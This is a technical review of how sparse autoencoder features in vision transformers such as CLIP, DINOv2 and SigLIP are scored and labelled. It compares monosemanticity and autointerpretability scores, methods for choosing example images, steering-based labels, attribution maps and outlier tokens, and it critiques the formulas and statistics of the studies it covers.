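Cropping removes surroundings that some features depend on. In CLIP ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues classified 7,247 of 24,576 features as global in scope because their activation maps changed substantially when the crop moved by one patch. These features respond most strongly to outlier tokens, so a crop of the active patches might show only blank sky even though the activation depended on information from the whole scene. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) likewise warns that explanations based on top images or tokens work only for spatially localised features.

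A crop can also be too small to recognise. A single patch of 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged to fill the judging encoder's input, may be little more than a blur of colour, and two such blurs can look alike whatever they came from. A value like 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret unless crops have their own uniform level, measured on random crops of the same size. The method does not work for features that fire only on a class token, which has no patches to crop.

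### An autointerpretability score for image patches

Chiaburu and colleagues compared MS with a score computed on parts of images. They trained 27 autoencoders on patch tokens from three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three datasets (bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes and the object collection Caltech 101). Each pairing of encoder and dataset had an L1, a Top-K and a matching-pursuit autoencoder.

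Their autointerpretability score (AIS) adapts a method from language models. It measures how well a short description of a feature predicts where the feature is active:

1. LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images, writes a caption for each cell of the 4 by 4 grid, concentrating on texture, shape and colour.
2. For each feature, the software finds the ten images with the highest average activation. The language model Gemma receives the captions of five of them, with the activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence description of what the feature responds to.
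3. Gemma then receives this description and the captions of ten new images, the other five top images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of their 160 cells.
4. The AIS is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

This score can catch the mistake in the retriever example. Suppose grass fills half the cells in each of the five top images, the dog fills the other half, and neither appears in the random images. The description "grass" could score 1, while "retriever" would lead Gemma to predict activity in the dog's cells, where the feature is inactive, for a correlation of −0.33.

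The score still depends partly on whole images, because half of the ten images activate the feature strongly and the random ones usually do not. Suppose Gemma could identify the five active images but could not locate the feature within them, and so predicted the maximum in all of their cells. The correlation would still be 0.58 for a feature that fills half of each active image, though only 0.18 for one that fills a single cell. A feature that covers a large area can therefore score well even if its description fits only the scene.

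Shuffling the captions reduced the average AIS from 0.35 to −0.01 for one of the autoencoders, so the captions contain the relevant information. The average also depended on the size of the language model, varying between 0.20 and 0.35 on the same features across versions of Gemma with 2 to 26 billion parameters.

### How the two scores disagreed

The next table averages Chiaburu and colleagues' results over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

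| Autoencoder | Active entries | Average MS | Average AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-K | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit has the lowest MS in all nine combinations, and Top-K has the lowest AIS in all nine. The correlation between the two scores across the 27 autoencoders is about −0.33, calculated from the published averages.

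Chiaburu and colleagues also measured reconstruction, the share of active entries, connectivity and two properties of the dictionary. Coherence is the highest similarity between any two feature directions, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score is higher when feature directions are far from any real patch vector. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation beyond ±0.6, their threshold for a high correlation. The correlation is about −0.91 between active entries and coherence, 0.79 between active entries and OOD score, and −0.86 between coherence and OOD score. They conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to verify that features are interpretable.

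Even the three high correlations mostly reflect the choice of autoencoder. All nine L1 autoencoders have a coherence of 0.21 or 0.31, while the other 18 are between 0.75 and 1.00. Because the 27 points fall into these clusters, the correlations are weak evidence of how the measures are related within one kind of autoencoder.

### How much could the unit explain?

Chiaburu and colleagues' MS uses the same per-image maximum as their connectivity score and compares whole-image embeddings, so one strongly active patch is enough to give an image full weight. AIS compares the average activation in each cell with a caption of that cell only. A wheel feature could therefore score low on MS and high on AIS, and the difference in unit, whole image or single cell, could explain some of the disagreement.

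A simpler cause is probably more important. Chiaburu and colleagues use a different formula for MS, which also appears in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It divides the weighted sum by the number of pairs, not by the total weight:

MS = (sum of a(n) × a(m) × s(n, m)) / (number of pairs)

Under the preprint's formula, a feature that fires on few images scores close to zero, however similar those images are. If a feature fires at full strength on 1% of the images, and those are all identical, the preprint's formula gives about 0.0001, while the published formula gives 1. The preprint reports a score of 1.00, which its formula would give only if the feature were fully active on virtually every image, so its results cannot have come from that formula.

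Chiaburu and colleagues' results fit this explanation closely. In all nine combinations, MS ranks the three autoencoders by their share of active entries, with L1 first and matching pursuit last. The overall correlation between MS and that share is only about 0.48, because the scores also differ greatly between encoders and datasets. Bird photographs always give the highest MS of the three datasets, probably because every image shows a bird. The model that supplied the embeddings for scoring also differed by encoder. It was SigLIP when the standard vision transformer was being studied, and DINOv2 when SigLIP was.

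The formula also makes two of the paper's comparisons unreliable. Chiaburu and colleagues report MS values of 0.0004 to 0.106 for their patch autoencoders, far below the roughly 0.1 to 0.6 they cite for Pach and colleagues' image-level ones. The two ranges are on different scales, so the gap doesn't show that patch features are less monosemantic. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that DINOv2's original dimensions had a higher MS than autoencoder features at all four layers they tested. Original dimensions are active to some extent on nearly every image, which raises their score under this formula.

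The average AIS of 0.297 for the original dimensions at layer 2 is based on only 19 of the 200 dimensions selected. Chiaburu and colleagues left out a feature when both its predicted and true activations were all zero, which removed the other 181.

### Which features receive a score

The AIS covers only 200 of the 12,288 features in each dictionary, or 1.6%. Chiaburu and colleagues drop features with fewer than 320 active cells, rank the rest by mean activation over all cells and images, and keep the top 200. In an L1 autoencoder where half of all entries are active, nearly every feature should pass the minimum, so the selection depends mostly on the ranking, which favours features that are common, strong and spread over much of the image.

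In bird photographs, such features often respond to the scenery. The two that Chiaburu and colleagues chose for their user study respond to branches and to water, and the example description they print is about green vegetation. A feature for beaks could be just as monosemantic but would have a much lower mean activation because beaks fill so little of the image. The published averages are therefore weak evidence about small parts, where whole-image and patch-level scores should differ most. The paper describes the filter only for choosing features to explain, so MS was presumably averaged over the whole dictionary. If so, the two scores also cover different sets of features.

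The user study is too small to settle which score is better. Sixteen people gave usable answers about the two features. They wrote a description from five images, then marked the activation in each cell of ten more as low, medium or high. The researchers computed one AIS per image from the human answers and another from Gemma's. Over the 14 images with any activation, the two scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so people and Gemma tended to find the same images easy. Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both features, at 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. With only two features, the study could not test whether people would rank features as AIS does.

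The comparison of 27 averages does not show how well the scores agree within a dictionary, where they can agree closely even if their averages do not. Filus and Pokuciński compared their overlap score with MS on individual features and found a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 DINOv3 autoencoders. Both scores use one vector per image, so this agreement does not show that either would match a patch-level score.

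Chiaburu and colleagues could use their existing autoencoders to test whether scoring whole images or cells makes a difference. They would compute MS for the same 200 features on whole images and on the 16 cells, using the published formula and the same judging encoder, then correlate each version with AIS across features. If the cell version correlated much more strongly with AIS, the choice of unit would explain much of the disagreement between MS and AIS. Adding features that occupy only one or two cells would show whether the result also holds for small parts.

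## How does the choice of example images change a feature's automatic label?

A dictionary of thousands of features is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers usually show a model a few images that strongly activate a feature and ask what the images have in common. The same feature can get different labels depending on how the researchers chose the images and marked the active patches.

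### From patch activations to a sentence

Several later studies adapt a procedure from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They designed it for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. Their autoencoder reads a layer in the language part of the model, not in its vision encoder, but each image still supplies many token vectors. The procedure has five steps:

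1. They run 46,684 images through the model and record each feature's activation on the 576 tokens of each image.
2. For each feature, they average the 576 activations to get one score per image, and keep the five images with the highest scores.
3. They black out all but the most active patches.
4. A larger vision-language model, LLaVA-OV-72B, describes what the five masked images have in common, or reports that it finds nothing.
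5. A small language model shortens the description to a phrase such as "Train tracks", and a segmentation model marks everything in the image that fits the phrase. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the marked region and the active patches share, divided by the area that either covers.

Across 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 on randomly chosen images. That baseline is easy to beat because most features are inactive almost everywhere in a random image, so no label can overlap with them. The average IoU was 0.39 for materials and 0.10 for colours. Zhang and colleagues found that some labels with a low IoU still described the active region correctly. Human experts accepted 75% of labels in a sample of 60, and GPT-4o accepted 89% in a sample of 600.

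*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the 25 images with the highest activation instead of five.

### How the rule reorders the images

Averaging in step 2 is only one way to score each image. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one of image A's 196 patches and 0 on the rest, while in image B it has an activation of 1 on 98 patches and 0 on the rest.

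| Rule | Image A | Image B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | A |
| Mean over the active patches | 10 | 1 | A |
| Mean of the ten strongest patches | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Mean over all patches | 0.05 | 0.5 | B |
| Number of active patches | 1 | 98 | B |

Under the mean over all patches, A would rank higher only if its single patch had an activation above 98. For a feature that responds to eyes, ranking by the maximum selects the images with the strongest response to an eye, however small the eye is in the frame. Ranking by the mean selects close-ups in which eyes take up many patches, and a model given five close-ups might label the feature "faces seen from very near". Lim and colleagues rank their reference images by the mean, which also favors images where the feature is active over a large area.

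When images are ranked by their maximum patch activation, one unusual patch is enough to put an image at the top, even if the feature is inactive in every other patch. Ranking by the mean is less sensitive to such patches and suits features for things that normally fill large areas, such as grass or water.

Chiaburu and colleagues use both rules, the mean for their autointerpretability score and the maximum for their Monosemanticity Score, so a feature's two scores may depend on different images.

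*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) divides each image into clusters and multiplies the feature's mean activation by the highest IoU between its active patches and any one cluster. If the 98 active patches in image B coincide with a cluster, B keeps its score of 0.5. If the best overlap is 0.4, the score drops to 0.2. In the paper's example, a feature for rice also fires on a shelf of a similar colour. Ranking such images lower gives the labelling model a more consistent set of images, but it also removes evidence that the feature responds partly to colour.

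### Top patches instead of top images

Whole images are of little help in labeling some features, however the images are ranked. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes Top-K autoencoders for the layers of three encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on class labels. People annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. Features in early layers often fired on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, and annotators could not tell from the top images what these features responded to. They were therefore also shown the patches with the highest activation.

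One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the patch grid, not when they are split between patches. An image may contain dozens of corners, so a person or model looking at the whole picture would have little chance of discovering that alignment matters.

The evidence for top patches comes from the researchers' own experience rather than a controlled comparison. Their user study, with 16 people from outside the field, found that autoencoder features were easier to interpret than the encoder's original dimensions in every layer. Participants saw both in the new format, so the study does not measure how much the patches helped.

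Ranking patches is close to ranking images by their maximum activation, except that one image can appear several times. If a feature fires on half of one photograph, that photograph could supply all the top patches, so a developer would need to limit how many come from each image. A single patch can also show too little to identify what the feature responds to. For example, one feature in the sixth layer fires on the foreheads of different animals, but a patch of forehead might look like any other fur.

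Neither format suits features that respond to a patch's position, such as one row of the grid. Their top patches have no visible content in common, so a labelling model that receives only cropped patches would have to return no label or describe a texture the patches don't share. The paper finds these features by calculating how well a patch's position predicts whether the feature is active there, and then plots the average activation at each position.

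Stevens and colleagues start from a region of an image instead of a feature. A user highlights patches, and the software adds up each feature's activations over them. It then shows the features with the largest sums, along with other images that strongly activate them. Like the mean, a sum favours features that cover a large area, but here only the area within the highlighted region counts, so a sky feature cannot come first merely because sky fills the rest of the photograph.

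When the highlighted patches were on a blue jay's wing, the search found a feature for blue feathers. Suppressing that feature changed a CLIP-based classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage, which supports the label.

A feature's label also depends on which collection the example images come from. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, they found a feature that also fires on Brazilian images, but its top images in ImageNet were lamps. A model given only the hand-picked images could have labelled it "Brazil". ImageNet examples can also mislead, because if ImageNet contained few Brazilian scenes, the top images for a genuine Brazil feature would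 have to include other subjects.

### Masks, heatmaps and a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of displaying the same top images, and a method that needs no example images. They ranked images by mean activation over all patches and gave the top five to a vision-language model. Masks showed only the active patches, while heatmaps showed the whole image with the active patches tinted green.

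In the method without examples, called steering, the vision encoder receives a plain white image. The researchers then add the feature's direction to the vector at every position j in one layer:

x′[j] = x[j] + α × d[s]

Here d[s] is the feature's column in the decoder matrix, and α, chosen using 500 features, sets the strength. The language model describes the altered white image. A hybrid method adds the direction while showing the model the top five images.

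The autoencoders had 8,192 features, with 25 active per patch, and took their input from a middle layer of the vision encoders in Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 tokens per image and InternVL3's produces 256. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B each labeled the features from their own encoder.

Ferrando and colleagues scored the labels in four ways. Besides IoU, they measured the CLIP similarity between each label and the active parts of top images from a separate set. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the label and recorded the feature's mean activation on them. The fourth score, AUROC, is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random real image does, so 0.5 is chance level.

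| Encoder and method | IoU | CLIP similarity | Activation on generated images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3, top images, masks | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.723 |
| Gemma 3, top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid, masks | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.461 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 0.838 |
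| InternVL3, steering | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.655 |
| InternVL3, top images, masks | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.768 |
| InternVL3, top images, heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.775 |
| InternVL3, hybrid, masks | 0.228 | 0.199 | 0.254 | 0.823 |
| InternVL3, hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 0.833 |

The hybrid equals or beats plain top images in every comparison where both use the same display. Its lead is less uniform at a later layer of Gemma 3, where steering alone has the highest IoU (0.204) and the hybrid with heatmaps has the highest AUROC (0.908).

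Masks give a higher IoU and CLIP similarity than heatmaps, but a lower AUROC. Part of the masks' advantage arises because IoU and CLIP similarity compare the label with the active patches, and a model shown only those patches has little else to describe.

Scores based on generated images penalise a label less for naming a neighbouring object. Stable Diffusion draws a whole scene, so "a bird on a branch" would probably produce branches as well as a bird, and a branch feature would fire. Heatmaps keep the surroundings visible, which may help the model recognise a region that looks like a meaningless texture on its own. The higher AUROC of heatmap-based labels could therefore come from better labels, from the weaker penalty for wrong ones, or from both.

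A control experiment gives context for the small differences in IoU and CLIP similarity. For 1,000 Gemma 3 features, Ferrando and colleagues replaced each feature's direction with a random vector of the same length. AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 and activation on generated images from 0.353 to 0.008, but IoU fell only from 0.204 to 0.149 and CLIP similarity from 0.186 to 0.179. Labels for random directions thus keep nearly three quarters of the IoU and 96% of the CLIP similarity, so these two scores do little to separate good labels from bad ones.

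### Background features with animal labels

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for labels that describe the wrong part of the image. They took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between steering and top-image labels, and had Gemma 3 sort the labels into background, animal and other. The table counts the features whose steering label was background but whose top-image label was animal.

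| Encoder | Display | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3 | Masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The paper reports 47.7% for top images with heatmaps in Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%. In one example, the top images produced a label about a bird perched among blossoms. Steering produced a description of intertwined branches with dark berries, and the hybrid produced "Flowering tree branch."

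The researchers selected the features on which the two methods differed most, so these percentages are not error rates for the whole dictionary. In the Gemma 3 autoencoder, 125 features are 1.6% of the 7,690 live ones. The true share could be higher, since other features may have the same problem with a smaller difference in IoU, but nothing here suggests that it is close to 40%.

The count also treats the steering label as correct, so by definition steering never gives a background feature an animal label. The table leaves out errors in the opposite direction. The high IoU of the steering labels is some evidence that they are right, but choosing the features with the largest differences favours those on which steering scored well by luck.

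Steering may also bias labels toward backgrounds. It adds the feature's direction at every position, so a feature that normally occupies one patch covers the whole image, and the model might describe it as a texture. The language model can also invent content. When given the white image without any steering, the largest Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly described blank white space.

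Even so, masks reduce the number of background features with animal labels by more than 80% in both encoders. Some animal labels remain, perhaps because blacking out a bird in front of foliage can leave a bird-shaped hole. If the researchers selected the 300 features separately for each display, the two counts describe different features, and the effect of masks on a given feature is less certain.

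Agreement between methods is a useful check. In both encoders, top-image labels tended to score better on generated images when they were similar in meaning to the steering labels. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three labels for each Gemma 3 feature and discarded features whose best label had an IoU below 0.2 or an activation below 0.3 on generated images. About 5,000 features remained, so roughly a third of the live dictionary had no label that passed.

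### Predicting which of two images activates a feature more

Gu and colleagues argue that IoU and CLIP similarity are too coarse for features that distinguish similar birds or cars. Instead, they tested each explanation by giving it to GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model from OpenAI, along with two new images. The model had to predict which image activated the feature more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

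The researchers trained a separate patch autoencoder for each combination of their two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four datasets: the bird collections NABirds and CUB, a collection of cars, and ImageNet. NABirds and ImageNet had 100 million training vectors each, while CUB and the car collection had 25 million each. This test did not include the class-token autoencoders.

For each combination, Gu and colleagues chose 5,000 pairs of images, five for each of 1,000 patch features. The images in a pair had to be more alike, as measured by the encoder, than 99% of random pairs. The feature's activation on one image could be at most 15% of its activation on the other. These conditions make it hard to answer from a general impression of the two images.

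The explanations combined several kinds of evidence. Top images came with a coloured overlay of the activations, and bottom images were those with the lowest activation. The researchers also produced reconstructions, which show what a picture looks like when the feature becomes weaker or stronger. To make one, they change the vector of each strongly active patch:

x′[j] = x[j] + (γ − 1) × z[j] × d[s]

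Here z[j] is the feature's activation on patch j. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 4 quadruples its activation. The altered vectors pass through the last layer of the encoder, and a separate decoder network turns them back into a picture.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each kind of explanation. The text label was written from the top images.

| Dataset and encoder | Text label | Top images | Top images and reconstructions | Top and bottom images | Top and bottom images, and reconstructions |
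|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
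| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding bottom images to top images raises average accuracy from 66.8% to 71.7%, and adding reconstructions as well raises it by only one more point. Bottom images help the model rule out properties that all the top images share but that are unrelated to the feature. They also take almost no extra work to find, because the ranking that finds the top images also finds them.

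The evidence for reconstructions is weaker, although adding them to top and bottom images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. The printed instructions for top and bottom images do not mention an activation overlay, but those that add reconstructions do. If the inputs matched the instructions, some of the gain may come from the overlay. In a smaller test on NABirds, replacing the overlay with outlines around active patches reduced accuracy with top images from 70.6% to 67.0%, so the display alone can affect accuracy more than the reconstructions do.

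When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the encoder, the patch feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The reconstructed images may therefore also show the effects of other features.

Results also vary with the sample of features. For DINOv3 on NABirds, top images gave 66.3% in the main test, but 70.6% and 63.4% in two smaller tests of 200 features. Comparisons within one row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between separate tests, because the model judges the same pairs throughout a row.

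The text labels lose information that the images contain. In one of the smaller tests, a label written from top images, bottom images and reconstructions gave 67.1% accuracy, compared with 72.9% when the model received the images themselves. Adding reconstructions to top and bottom images did not improve the written label. The usual scores did not reflect these differences. Across the same four sets of evidence, CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and IoU between 0.232 and 0.248.

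This experiment cannot show how often a background feature gets an animal label, because Gu and colleagues excluded the features most at risk of that error, those with more than 20% of their activation on the background.

Class-token features have no active patches to mask or highlight, and the picture decoder accepts only patch vectors. Gu and colleagues therefore score each patch feature by multiplying its activation by the class-token feature's sensitivity to it. They then combine the directions of the highest-scoring patch features and change the patch vectors along the combined direction.

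In a test of 128 class-token features from NABirds, with five images each, the feature changed in the intended direction 87.0% of the time, more often than single patch features did. In the reconstructions for one class-token feature from the cars dataset, headlights become taller and brighter as the feature gets stronger. No one has yet tested whether such pictures lead to more accurate labels for class-token features.

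### Names without example images

A label can also come from the feature's direction alone. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained autoencoders on CLIP's vector for the whole image. CLIP's text encoder T turns a word v into a vector in the same space, so they give each feature the word whose vector points most nearly the same way:

name(s) = the word v with the highest cosine similarity between d[s] and T(v)

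The vocabulary was the 20,000 most frequent English words. The calculation uses no images, so neither the aggregation rule nor the image collection can affect the name.

The vocabulary can also change a feature's label, because the method used by Rao and colleagues always returns the nearest available word, even if no word fits. Two features for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridges". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the features received those names. When they instead removed the word for bridge, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of the corresponding types.

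Rao and colleagues didn't need example images to choose the names, but they did need them to check the names. They showed people the top images for features with high, medium and low cosine similarity, and asked whether the images had a common theme and whether the name described it. Features with lower similarity had less consistent images, so low similarity is some indication of a poor fit. Some consistent features still had inaccurate names, which may reflect gaps in the vocabulary.

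*Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses words instead of images as examples. It trains CLIP to produce sparse features directly, then finds which of 98,619 words activate each feature most. For most features, these words matched the content of the top images from a random sample of 80,000. This is a stronger check than the nearest direction alone, because the word has to activate the feature.

Both methods depend on images and text sharing one space. CLIP's training aligns only its final image vector with text, so the same comparison may not work for patch tokens in its middle layers. DINOv2 was trained without text, so naming its features this way would first require a learned mapping into a space that contains words.

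## Does an active patch contain what made the feature fire?

In early layers, an active patch usually contains what made the feature fire, but exceptions become more common with depth. Attention mixes information across the whole image, so a feature can fire on a patch of floor because of an object on the other side of the picture.

A single attention step can cause this. In a simplified version with one attention head and no normalisation, the step changes the vector at position j to

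x′[j] = x[j] + sum over k of a[j, k] × V x[k]

Here a[j, k] is the weight that token j gives to token k, and V is a learned matrix. If a feature has encoder weights w and no offsets, its value before the ReLU is

w · x′[j] = w · x[j] + sum over k of a[j, k] × (w · V x[k])

The first term comes from the patch's own vector, and the sum comes from the tokens it attends to. Suppose the first term is −1 for a floor patch, which attends with weight 0.3 to an object patch for which w · V x[k] is 10. The total is 2, so the feature fires on the floor patch. If the first term is also −1 for the object patch, but that patch attends to itself with a weight of only 0.05, its total is −0.5 and the feature does not fire there. The activation map would highlight the floor and leave out the object.

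### Tracing an activation back to the image

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak trained a Matryoshka autoencoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 million ImageNet patches. For every input patch p in image I, they calculated an attribution score A(p | z, I), which estimates how much the patch contributed to a feature's activation z. The map of these scores is the feature's effective receptive field (ERF) in that image.

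Their preferred attribution method, AttnLRP, works backwards from the feature's activation through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer. At each step it divides the activation among the inputs that produced it, with special rules for attention.

Han and colleagues named one feature in layer 22 "Despair". Its highest activation is on a patch of background floor, but the ERF highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. The paper's abstract also mentions a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose, not just an open mouth. The conference poster gives a roaring mouth as an example of evidence outside the active region. Neither the abstract nor the poster includes a test with the mouth alone, so the mouth's exact role is unclear.

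ERFs also work for class-token features, which have no active patches to display. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) describes one that draws on green regions across the whole scene. The paper also discusses a layer-22 feature for "three" whose most active patches seem arbitrary. The feature's ERFs highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

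ERFs also have an aggregation problem. AttnLRP gives each patch a vector of scores, one per channel, and Kim and colleagues use the vector's Euclidean norm as the patch's score. This discards the signs, so evidence against a feature can look like evidence for it. An example in their appendix shows that the choice of aggregation can change how locations rank. One location has channel scores of (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4). The second ranks higher by the sum, but the first ranks higher by the sum of absolute values.

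To estimate how often the evidence for a feature lies outside its active patches, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the effective receptive field. The count peaked at about 14 in layer 22. Few such features appeared before layer 9, and those few fired only on the class token.

A count of 14 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of roughly 8% to 22%. The sample may also be unrepresentative if it consists of the first features in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Those features belong to the smallest nested dictionary, which has to reconstruct the input by itself and so tends to learn broad concepts. The poster calls the 100 features random, which would remove this problem. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective.

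### What inserting patches into a blank image can prove

To test the ERFs, Han and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches of the original in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. They ranked the patches either by attribution score or by the activation map. The workshop version of the paper plots the results for layers 9, 16 and 22. Ranking by attribution restored the activation faster at all three layers, and AttnLRP was the fastest of the attribution methods. Attribution helped slightly even for features whose evidence was local. The paper doesn't report the areas under the curves, so it gives no number for the size of the advantage at each layer.

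The test can show that a set of patches is sufficient to activate a feature on a blank background. It cannot show that the feature needs those patches, or that they are the only ones that would work. Take an invented image with pills in patch A and a frowning face in patch B:

| What the feature needs | Blank image plus A | Blank image plus B | Original without A | Original without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
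| A only | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Both A and B | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Either A or B | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |

If a researcher inserts A first and the feature fires, the feature might require A, or B might activate it equally well. To establish that the "Despair" feature requires both pills and a face, a researcher would have to insert each alone and remove each from the original image.

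Han and colleagues tried removing patches, but left out the results because the activation fell to zero immediately under every method. This undercuts the abstract's statement that their method is better at both recovering and suppressing features. Removing the most active patches worked just as well, so those patches may matter too, or the features may be so fragile that removing almost any patch brings their activation to zero. Removing random patches would help distinguish between these explanations.

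A random order would also be a useful control for insertion. Zhang included one when testing attribution maps for a classifier's predictions. On the original DeiT-III, the area under the insertion curve was 0.20 higher for the maps than for random order. How the models compared depended on the scoring method. Some pruned and retrained versions had a larger advantage over random order than the original did, but a lower insertion score relative to their confidence on the full image.

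Mostly blank images are also unlike anything in CLIP's training data. Isolated squares have sharp artificial edges, and attention has little else to draw on, so a feature might respond to a few inserted patches in a way it never would in a photograph. Kim and colleagues are more cautious than the original paper. They treat insertion as a proxy for sufficiency, say they do not claim "formal causal identification", and have changed the C in the method's acronym, CaFE, from "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored".

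### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) provides evidence from removing image content instead of inserting it. It describes "Elsewhere" concepts in DINO encoders, which are active on many patches but not on the object they depend on. For example, an Elsewhere concept for rabbits fires around the rabbit and stops firing when the rabbit is removed. For a wide range of ImageNet classes, an Elsewhere concept is among the few concepts most important to classification.

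The activation map of such a concept is almost the reverse of its evidence map. Someone who sees only the active patches would call it a background feature. If the evidence is on a rabbit, "rabbit" would be a reasonable label, even though the feature would look like one of the mislabelled background features that Ferrando and colleagues counted. Nobody has checked how many of those features depend on the animal in the foreground.

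### A few patches that describe the whole image

Outlier tokens are an extreme case of patch tokens that carry information from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. Outlier tokens tend to occur where a patch looks much like its neighbours, so overwriting its content loses little information.

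Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what they contained. A classifier could identify the grid position of an ordinary patch token 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for an outlier token. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they were far better for classifying the whole image, with accuracy of 79.1% on aircraft models and 85.2% on cars, compared with 17.1% and 10.8% for ordinary tokens. A feature that fires on an outlier token in the sky may therefore be responding to an aeroplane elsewhere in the image.

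Whether an encoder has outliers depends on its size and training. Darcet and colleagues tested six sizes of DINOv2 and found outliers only in the three largest, but they also found them in Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reproduces their main findings and confirms that models with more than 300 million parameters are prone to outliers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the outliers to a small set of neurons that add very large values to certain tokens.

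Registers give the encoder another place to store this information, and the outliers disappear from the patches. The *DINOv3* (2025) paper compares registers with other remedies in a 7-billion-parameter model. Registers eliminated the high-norm outliers, while a modified attention mechanism only reduced their number.

Removing outliers may not make the remaining patches purely local. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) proposes that training encourages a shortcut that spreads image-wide information into patch tokens more than the patches' content justifies. It calls this "semantic diffusion" and treats it as the underlying problem.

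### Moving the crop by one patch

Ro and colleagues use the instability of outlier tokens to separate local features from global ones. For CLIP ViT-B/16, they resize an image to 15 by 15 patches and take two 14 by 14 crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 169 patches with identical pixels. They differ only in the grid positions of these shared patches and in their remaining 27 patches.

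They then used the earth mover's distance to compare how the class token's attention was distributed over the shared patches in each crop. This is the shortest average distance, in patch widths, that attention would have to move to turn one crop's attention map into the other's. Averaged over all attention heads and 1,000 images, it was 5.39 for outlier tokens and 2.50 for other tokens.

Two random points on a 13 by 13 grid are just under seven patches apart on average, so a distance of 5.39 means that moving the crop by one patch scatters the outliers almost at random. Part of the gap between 5.39 and 2.50 comes from the number of tokens. Attention on two or three outliers moves with them, while attention spread over more than a hundred ordinary patches changes less when a few of those patches change. But the number of tokens does not explain why the outliers move at all.

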